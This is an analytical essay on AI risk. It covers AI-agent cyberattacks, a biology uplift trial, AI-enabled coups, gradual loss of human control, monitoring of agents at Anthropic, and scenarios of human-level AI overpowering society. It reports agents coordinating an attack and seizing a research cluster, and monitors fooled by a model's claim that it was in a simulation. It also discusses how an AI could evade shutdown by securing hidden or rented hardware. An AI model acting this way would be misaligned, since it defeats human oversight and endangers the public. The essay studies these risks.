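In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers using AI to find and exploit weaknesses with no human involvement. The evidence came from an exposed server whose operator wrote notes in Russian and seemed interested in French websites, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Such tools trade stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated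 AI cyberattack* (2026).

The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports the newest case, from December, in which Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool that coordinates AI agents, to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruders reached subscriber records and gave themselves a way back into three servers within 13 minutes. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that in October an operation under the same name had used 44 agents to check at least 19 organisations for weaknesses.

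Switzerland has confirmed five attacks that used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These counts can't be used to estimate a success rate, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that worked.

State spy agencies already had skilled hackers, so AI mainly lets them do more. It may make a bigger difference to amateurs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. In November 2026 the FBI warned that another open-source tool, ARTEX, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks*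 (2026). Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned over a year and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

Nicholas Butts of Microsoft told NDTV that AI is still not a better hacker than the best human. But most criminals don't need the best hacker, and Butts added that attackers still get in through weaknesses that have existed for years. Some attackers also use AI labour without paying for it. Google's security firm Mandiant found them running AI models on victims' accounts, in some cases at a cost of more than $100,000 a day.

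### Whether defenders gain as much

The usual reply is that defenders get the same labour. Anthropic argued that the abilities that helped the spies also make Claude crucial for defence, and its staff used Claude to investigate the campaign. Defenders also have advantages over attackers. A software company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and it doesn't have to hide what it is doing.

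After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a repair, and every customer has to install it. Before every customer has installed it, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. They increasingly use AI to do this, according to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*.

Suppose the mill takes 30 days to install a repair, and attackers need 10 days to turn the published repair into an attack. The mill is then exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the time attackers need to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. If AI also lets the mill install repairs within a day, the exposure disappears. But a mill whose furnaces depend on 20-year-old software may have to stop production to update it, however capable its AI is.

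Help Net Security reports Google's finding that disclosures and exploits of software flaws nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Exploits of unpatched flaws reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Some of the extra disclosures may be defenders' own discoveries, and August may have been an unusual month, so these figures don't prove that attackers are winning. AI also wastes defenders' time. After a pair of patches in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and the security community had to check each one.

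The defenders' reply is therefore strongest where defenders get a new model at least as early as attackers, can afford to run it, and can fix the flaws it finds before anyone exploits them. A large bank might manage all this, but a small hospital probably can't. The reply is weaker in biology, where protecting people from a new disease means manufacturing and distributing tests, medicines and vaccines, which could take months even if AI designed them quickly.

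### A trial with 153 novices

It therefore matters a great deal whether AI makes a biological attack easier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this question in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could use the internet and leading models from mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

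Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, this difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most notably growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. Even this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059).

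In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62 (a large benefit). They had designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

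The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about the systems of late 2026. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A human-level AGI might watch through a camera and correct mistakes as an experienced colleague would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

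The task in the trial was also easier than it would be in reality because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Even willing specialists can fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s were unsuccessful. Developers still take the danger seriously. Anthropic says it has blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and has restricted biology further in its latest models, according to an Associated Press report published by WDBO.

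### Replacing people who can refuse

Seizing a country usually takes many more accomplices than committing a crime. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials who can refuse an order with systems that can't. In outline, it could happen like this:

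1. A government gives more of its military and official work to AI, for ordinary reasons such as cost and speed.
2. The systems obey one leader, or someone who helped build them gives them a secret loyalty that inspectors miss.
3. The people who used to do the work lose their posts, along with their power to obstruct.
4. The leader gives an unlawful order, and the systems carry it out.

Davidson and colleagues add that a few people in an AI company or government might have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to gain power before anyone else could respond.

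If a coup needs ten commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If copies of one system with the same 80% chance replace them, and all respond alike, the chance is 80%. But the same uniformity could prevent a coup, because all ten copies will refuse if developers successfully train the system to refuse unlawful orders. Much then depends on who can change the system's rules and whether anyone else would notice. Davidson and colleagues recommend explicit rules against helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and several independent suppliers for critical government systems.

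One objection is that their scenario concerns AI more capable than people, and sometimes robots that can fight. A system that works only through a computer can't do a soldier's physical work, such as holding a bridge. As long as armies consist of people, some units can refuse to fire, although that doesn't always stop a government. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and went ahead.

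A government could use human-level AGI to do more of the desk work of repression, such as reading citizens' messages. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of about 16 million people. Spending one minute a day on each citizen's messages would take 267,000 hours of work a day, or about 33,000 people on eight-hour shifts. About 11,000 copies of a human-level system, running around the clock at human speed, could do the same work, and the computation used to train Grok 4 could run 160,000 copies for a year. Anthropic has already found people trying to use Claude to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

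Courts, journalists and opposition parties could use AI to resist a coup, but this would fail if the plotters controlled the best systems or could cut off everyone else's access. The plotters would also have to trust their AI completely, because no human guards would be left to protect them from it. That might deter cautious people. If it didn't, the coup could give control of weapons and government offices to a system with aims of its own.

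### The cost of obedience

Much alignment research tries to make AI do what its developers or users intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that if this research succeeds, misuse could become more dangerous. A misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, but one that reliably followed its operators' wishes might help them seize power. Operators could not use an AGI to carry out a long plan if it kept abandoning the plan.

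They think the trade-off may be avoidable. Developers could align a system with the interests of everyone it affects, not just its user, and train it to resist misuse. But the same training methods can give a model new goals, and anyone who obtains its weights can often undo its safety training cheaply. Customers also tend to prefer an assistant that does as they ask. Even corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it, could allow the wrong person to redirect it.

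The GTG-1002 case partly supports them. Claude's invented findings slowed the spies down, but honest customers want Anthropic to stop the model from inventing things, and that fix would help spies too. If a project has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each works 90% of the time, the project succeeds about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time.

Refusals can offset much of this gain. If the model also has a 5% chance of recognising the harm at each step, and one refusal ends the project, the spy's chance of success falls from 82% to about 29%. In practice, the spy may just open another account and try again after a refusal. GTG-1002's operators also made each step look innocent, so a model that judged each request separately would have had little evidence of harm. Anthropic eventually caught them because it could see the sustained pattern of activity.

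In this trade-off, resistance to misuse deserves relatively more weight for human-level systems than for superhuman ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define AGI as superior to people in virtually every mental ability, and they assume in their takeover scenario that it could dominate humanity. A single disobedient purchasing agent can't do that, but a criminal with a thousand obedient assistants can already do serious damage. Obedience still matters, because agents can cause harm without a malicious user, as those that broke into Hugging Face did.

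Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest some measures that should reduce both risks: easing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments before release, clarifying who is liable for harm, and checking customers' identities. They are less sure about publishing a model's weights. Publication helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few people to monopolise powerful AI, but it lets anyone run the model without the developer watching.

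## Gradual loss of human influence over decisions

People can lose influence over an AI system even if nobody misuses it and it always follows instructions. Suppose a mill uses an AI system to draft purchase orders, and its purchasing manager approves each one. The orders are good, so after a year she approves only those above €50,000. Suppliers then start using agents that renegotiate prices every hour, and she relies instead on a weekly summary that the system writes. The mill's auditors use another AI to read the contracts because there are too many for people to read. When the manager retires, the owner does not replace her.

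The system now makes 10,000 decisions a day. A person who spent eight minutes on each could check 60 a day. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, the system makes about ten harmful ones a day, and a random check of 60 has only a 6% chance of catching any. The checker would need 12 days to have an even chance. Auditors have long worked from samples, and sampling still finds common faults. But it fails when the checker can't tell a good decision from a bad one, perhaps because each contract makes sense only alongside 400 others.

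The owner can still legally switch the system off, but competition can make that unprofitable. Suppose automation has cut the cost of making steel from €600 to €570 a tonne, and competition between automated mills has brought the price down to €580. If the mill went back to human managers, it would lose €20 a tonne, or €20 million a year if it makes a million tonnes. The owner has lost control through a series of steps that each saved money, without anyone deciding that this should happen.

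### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes, in two parts, how a whole society could gradually lose influence over its decisions. The first part concerns proxy goals. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for goals like helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can.

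Institutions would then get better at meeting their targets. A police force told to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them and hiding its failures. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world. For a while, people would notice such problems and improve the targets. Eventually that job would also become too complicated for them, and they would hand it to AI systems with measurable targets of their own. Many people really would be getting richer, so even well-informed observers would disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

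The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, because doing good work would get it more responsibility. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy doesn't solve this, since it also rewards the ones that only seem so. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He expected them to be useful and look harmless until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, left people unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the systems could gain more from the breakdown than from cooperating. For example, military forces might ignore their leaders' orders.

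One commenter on the essay doubted this last step, arguing that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another. The commenter added that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that doesn't make it likely. Another replied that many Chinese commanders had become warlords in the same period without much coordination. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did coordinate within days, though only to pass a test.

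Some readers took Christiano to mean that AI would never need to use force. Carl Shulman, who also studies risks from AI, corrected this in the comments, pointing out that AI systems in these scenarios end up controlling military power that people cannot overcome, and that a Vox article had missed this. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to the second part. In the first part, he thought people could probably build systems that avoided killing anyone for a while, but he expected a takeover by force to follow fairly soon. A gradual loss of influence may therefore come before open conflict.

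Christiano's argument applies only partly to human-level systems. He assumes AI will come to reason much better than people, so nobody can see through its manipulation. The mill's system is about as clever as its owner. It makes too many decisions for the owner to follow, but a suspicious owner could understand any one of them with enough time and help.

### Companies that trade with one another

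Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a story in which no single person or system is responsible. It is an earlier version of the web of automated production that Stix and colleagues used in their cost estimates. In outline:

1. Software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Largely automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another.
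3. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
4. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered.
5. People realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them.
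6. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition pushes companies in the same direction no matter who takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where one person can wander off but the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting a single company or AI system might likewise make little difference. In the version with automated banks, countries with strict rules either relax them or decline, and a government could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war.

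The early steps are much easier to believe than the last one. The mill has already reached the fourth step without any new invention. But an automated manager that served its shareholders at all well would warn them that drinking water was running out, since they need it to live. Even if the board had told it to stop consulting them because consultation slowed the company down, they would have good reason to reverse that decision. Critch's companies also have robots that can build almost anything, which is well beyond the abilities of a system that works remotely at a computer.

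### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more general reason to expect people to lose influence. Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
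3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. For example, a company can use its profits to influence laws.
6. If all these systems drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

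The second claim is the most original. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers have money because they work. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, which gives even a dictator some reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can give its citizens less attention.

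Culture depends on people too. In the past, an ideology that destroyed the communities that held it tended to die out with them, but one that AI systems passed on could survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

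Attempts to fix one system can weaken another. If wages collapse and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI, people keep an income but depend for it on a state that no longer relies on their work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy's direction, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to obtain land, energy or food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how widespread use of AI could lead to absolute disempowerment by eliminating jobs and leaving people unable to afford to live. This is easier to prevent than relative disempowerment, because a government can see that people are poor and send them money.

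This argument applies fairly directly to human-level systems, at least for work at a computer, because it depends only on machines doing most work more cheaply than people, rather than on AI outthinking people, as Christiano's does.

### Ordinary delegation and bureaucracy

Owners have always relied on managers they can't fully check, and ministers don't read every file. Christiano himself says the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, or the familiar problem of employing someone whose interests differ from yours.

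An owner who distrusts a human manager can hire another, who can learn the job from the files and the staff. The staff can refuse an order or talk to a journalist. They also spend their wages and vote, so even a bureaucracy that ignores the public is made up of members of the public. A mill that has handed all its work to AI and trained nobody to take over has lost these safeguards.

Delegation to AI may have gone too far if people can no longer reverse decisions without unacceptable losses, if AI systems mostly review each other's work, or if fewer people understand the work well enough to judge it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how complex legislation becomes. Legislative complexity is a poor measure by itself because laws were growing longer well before AI could draft them.

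### How much work Anthropic has handed over

Some of the most detailed figures on delegating work to AI come from AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI working without people). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

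Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

To build the index, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. Claude then studied how people and AI had done the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them (凤凰网, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). This method is the index's main weakness, because whether someone closely directed a task or merely supervised it is a matter of judgement, and a researcher who changed the plan in conversation would leave no record. About two-thirds of the work seems to be at level 3, so a slightly more generous rater could move a lot of it to level 4.

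A second Claude model is also a weak check on the first, because agreement between similar agents may only reflect a shared weakness, a risk described in Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness*. A better test would be to have human raters score a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

A less worrying possibility is that the index exaggerates Claude's share by missing new kinds of work that Anthropic's staff have moved on to. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a comparison with a set of tasks from January found no increase in wholly new human tasks.

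At level 4 a person still sets the task, so even an accurate 26% would not mean that people had lost influence over a quarter of the research. The figures on supervision are more informative. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and Mint reports that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person.

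People still decide what the monitors check for. But an automated reviewer can make the same mistake it is supposed to catch, as happened when monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation.

Companies also face pressure to automate more of the review process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a project needs 80 hours of writing and 20 hours of review. If AI writes ten times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 28, 71% of which is review. Even if writing were instant, the project would be only five times as fast, so a company that wants to go faster has to reduce human review or give more of it to AI.

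Outsiders have had only a partial view of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

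The finding also concerns speed, which is weak evidence about who makes the decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes more relevant measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert instructions. For now, such evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, a problem that CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out.

Data on other industries is older and less detailed. In 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of businesses' uses of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about half of uses on its chat website. Automated invoice sorting and automated hiring count the same, so the figure doesn't show how many important decisions businesses had handed over to AI.

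### Whether people keep the skills to check

Supervisors who rarely do the work themselves may get worse at judging it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

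*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who only had it write the code.

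Both studies cover short periods and particular skills, and neither shows that people have lost control of anything. But they suggest that a mill should not assume its staff can resume the work just because they once did it.

### Legal control and honest assistants

One objection is that owners and voters keep their legal powers. An owner can dismiss an AI manager more easily than a human one, and a parliament can require human approval for any decision. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to make them less democratic.

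This weakens the second of Kulveit and colleagues' claims, since political rights can evidently outlast a government's need for its citizens' work. But even Norway needs people to run its hospitals and police its streets, so neither pensioners nor oil states show what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone. Owning assets may not preserve people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

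AI could also make people better supervisors. An honest assistant could search the mill's 70,000 decisions from last week for the ones its owner would most dislike and explain them in plain language. One commenter on *What failure looks like* expected this to solve the first part of the problem by default. Shulman thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to improve alignment and undo much of the damage. Christiano himself thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

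This is a strong reply to the problem of understanding but a weaker one to that of competition. The honest assistant would also tell the owner, correctly, that going back to human managers would lose €20 a tonne. The owner could afford to go back only if the other mills did the same, which would take an agreement or a law. AI might help people negotiate one, but only if they already wanted it.

### Whether the theory could be wrong

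Relative disempowerment is compatible with rising incomes, better services and satisfied voters, so these improvements don't count against it. Since bad outcomes seem to confirm it, the theory appears to fit every outcome and therefore predict nothing.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a little unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and Christiano expects popular movements for reform. But they mostly assert that resistance would fail. Opposition has begun while people still hold nearly all the power. California has sued OpenAI, and Anthropic has called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development worldwide.

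Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause serious conflict before it arrives, much as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

Some versions of the theory make testable predictions. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance, in addition to other AI risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. Events could prove those dates wrong, but the scenarios alone can't justify so high a number.

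The claim that people can't take back decisions they have handed to AI is easier to test on a small scale. The owner of a mill that uses an AI system for purchasing could switch it off for one week a year and have staff do the work, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand. If the staff managed it each time at a cost the mill could bear, the claim would be wrong about that mill.

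## Whether human-level systems could overpower a society

The mill's owner can test whether his staff could still do the purchasing only because the system lets him switch it off. If it resisted, and copies at other firms helped it, people would have to win a conflict to regain control. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that they could lose, even to systems no cleverer than themselves. By defeat he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has five premises:

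1. AI systems can do what skilled people can do through a computer.
2. They become so numerous that their population and resources rival humanity's.
3. They share an aim that conflicts with ours.
4. They coordinate to pursue it.
5. They secure hardware that people can't shut down, and use it to gather enough money, allies and weapons to win.

Karnofsky assumes the motive, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing systems that join forces to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for other essays. He thinks the conclusion should worry people even before they consider motive, because hardly anything else on Earth could end civilisation if it tried. That is a good reason to investigate, but nobody can infer a probability from capability alone. The armed forces of most countries could overthrow the government, but in many of those countries they have not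 tried to in living memory.

### Ability and numbers

Karnofsky compares several hundred million copies of a human-level system with the US armed forces, which have less than a hundredth as many people. He thinks the systems could also earn money and buy more hardware, and might end up with an economy at least as big as the human one. Reaching that number of copies would take a training run far larger than any known in 2025. The best agents of mid-2026 completed about a sixth of freelance projects to a professional standard, so they did not yet match skilled remote workers.

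*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, however, that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do, because useful work may also depend on local information, special tools and permissions. Most copies would also be busy. One that buys scrap for a mill can't spend the day plotting unless nobody notices the missing work. If ten million copies could each divert 1% of their time unnoticed, the plot would have the equivalent of 100,000 full-time workers. The Manhattan Project employed somewhat more people at its peak, but it also had uranium, factories and government funding.

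Critics add that most of a person's power comes from their position in society rather than from their intelligence. A brilliant engineer with no job, bank account or legal rights can do very little. AI systems have no legal right to own property, and any money they earn goes to their owners. The mill's system can spend money only because the owner gave it access to his account, and he could have refused.

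This is a strong objection to the idea that a clever system would become powerful by itself. It is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's view, because he expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, since it is profitable. The owner gave his system access to his bank account, and his competitors did the same with their systems.

### Why no person has conquered the world

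*How dangerous is human-level AI?* asks why the many people who wanted to rule the world have all failed, and whether a machine of similar ability would fail for the same reasons. The essay assumes the machine pursues a goal, such as making paperclips, by whatever plan it expects to work best.

| What stops people | Whether it would stop the machine |
|---|---|
| Most don't want to rule the world | No, because the essay assumes a goal that taking over would serve |
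| Great ambition is exhausting | Probably not |
| Failure can mean prison or death | Possibly, if the machine expects to achieve more by working normally until someone shuts it down |
| They lack the skill or resources | Quite possibly, depending on its access to the outside world |
| One accident can kill them | Only until it can copy itself, since deleting files is easier than killing a person |
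| They can't redesign their own brains | Partly, since it could experiment on copies, but at first no faster than human engineers |
| Rivals seize most opportunities | Yes |
| They agree to share power | Unclear |

Rivals matter most for a system of ordinary ability. It could start an online business as easily as anyone else but would have no reason to expect above-average profits, because other systems like it would probably exist by then and would already have taken the best opportunities. People also tend to join forces against anyone who grows too strong, for example by raising taxes.

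Sharing power is harder for a machine than for a person. Rival politicians can bargain because each knows what the other wants and they expect to meet again. A machine that offered people a truce would reveal that it had thought about attacking them, which would give them a strong reason to switch it off at once.

Luck also matters. One commenter on the essay suggested that a would-be conqueror faces a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping him. The chance of getting past them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The commenter thought that one in a thousand ambitious AI systems might succeed, but on these numbers a thousand independent attempts would have only about a 4% chance of even one success. An even chance would require around 16,000 attempts, and long before then people would have seen thousands of failures and learned from them.

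Another commenter noted that nobody can seize the position of dictator of Earth because no such position exists. Dictators take over states that millions of people spent generations building. In Nintil, Ricón makes a similar point about Hitler. Hitler's plans depended on a grievance that many Germans already shared, and any number of blunders could have ruined them. Ricón thinks no amount of skilled persuasion would have won Germany over to making paperclips.

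Loyal copies of itself would give a machine one advantage over a human conqueror. A ruler has to stop soldiers from stealing, deserting or overthrowing him, and a commenter observed that an army of perfectly loyal copies would avoid those problems. Even a few such copies in critical posts might make a large difference. But this advantage depends on the copies sharing an aim, which Karnofsky assumes.

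### Whether rival systems would keep one another in check

If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might balance one another, so people facing a hostile system would have help from others just as capable. A large group of AI hackers would be much less threatening if banks and power companies had equally capable systems defending them.

Karnofsky replies in Cold Takes that this doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against us. The outcome then depends on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of people.

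The reply is correct, but it assumes that the systems would cooperate, which is the point in dispute. Systems that have gone wrong in different ways have no obvious reason to share a goal. If one mill's system pursues only that mill's profit, and a competitor's system only the competitor's, each conflicts with the other as much as with its owner. Either might do better by exposing the other's plot than by joining it. Karnofsky needs to give a reason for them to side with each other rather than with us, such as a shared fear of shutdown, and a way for them to trust one another.

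Karnofsky's reply is stronger if most systems are copies of one model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 organised themselves through a message board within days, which is evidence that similar agents can coordinate without a human organiser. Their method was no more sophisticated than Karnofsky's suggestion, in a footnote, that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other.

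The same case also shows that such coordination falls far short of a disciplined army's. Some agents left on ethical grounds, and the rest gained nothing from the attack. Managing a vast workforce is difficult even when everyone is loyal, since someone has to divide up the work and notice when the plan is wrong. Identical copies may understand one another well, but may also all share the same mistaken belief.

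The balance-of-power objection requires systems that warn people or stop the plot, but an agent that quietly leaves does neither. Competition between countries could make matters worse. A government that thought its rival was months ahead might rush out a system with few safeguards, and the resulting balance would be between two systems that neither government fully controlled.

### Hardware that people can't switch off

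At first, AI systems would run on computers that people own. In Karnofsky's scenario, they behave well while their numbers grow, then secure one or more "headquarters" where they can operate without interference. They might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, deceive a company into thinking that its servers were still doing its work, or make a deal with a government. A headquarters would look like a slightly odd business to outsiders, and it might be dangerous to attack by the time its purpose became clear.

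He also thinks it could be even more dangerous in some ways if people deliberately ran very few human-level systems, because an escaped system would find plenty of computing power for rent and little competition for it.

Writing on Nintil, Ricón was more doubtful that a large model could spread widely. GPT-3, for example, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes of memory, so running it on ordinary computers with 16 gigabytes each would require 22 of them. These would have to send partial results over the internet for every word the system produced, making it slow and easy to counter. The system could take over home computers to run simpler programs, as criminals already do, but its core would stay in a few large data centres. Ricón argued that the companies running those data centres could stop it if they had good security.

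Several reviewers of Ricón's essay disagreed with him. Carl Shulman thought that distributed computing was more practical than Ricón supposed, and that someone could seize a large share of a data centre's capacity without the owners noticing. Niccolò Zanichelli doubted that the big cloud companies were secure enough. He also cited a simulation in which training large models over the internet took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long as usual. In the worst case, the machines were spread over eight cities on three continents. Matthew McAteer pointed out that developers can compress models to fit on smaller machines.

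Ricón replied that the simulation used 64 specialised processors, whose owners would probably guard them better than people guard a home computer. He conceded that compression might prove him wrong. His argument suggests that a leading model probably couldn't hide on household devices, but it doesn't rule out rented or stolen servers. Criminals have run AI models on other people's accounts at a cost of more than $100,000 a day. At $2 an hour for each chip, that much money would pay for about 2,000 chips running around the clock.

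A government might build the AI's headquarters for it. Karnofsky's hypothetical training run takes 10³⁰ operations, which would cost about $1.4 trillion at $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A project that large would probably have government backing, and a government racing a rival might put the computers in a fortified site with its own power supply. The AI would then have well-defended hardware without recruiting accomplices, although the people inside could still cut the power.

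Sienicki and Sienicki explain that an off switch works only if people spot the dangerous activity in time, the activity is confined to machines they can reach, and stopping it doesn't create a worse hazard. Switching off one machine also may not stop a process that involves many. OpenAI's agents, for example, soon replaced the message board the company had taken offline. But they did not keep the research cluster they took over later in July, so they had gained control of hardware without making it safe from shutdown.

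### Acting in the physical world

Karnofsky argues that AI could be dangerous even without a body. He says we would be right to worry if a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet tried to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and that we should worry equally about AI.

The comparison shows that serious harm doesn't require a body. But the people on the other planet would still need somebody on Earth to do physical work, such as loading a lorry. Ricón concludes in Nintil that without advanced nanotechnology, an AGI needs either human cooperation or a decent number of general-purpose robots to gain any meaningful advantage.

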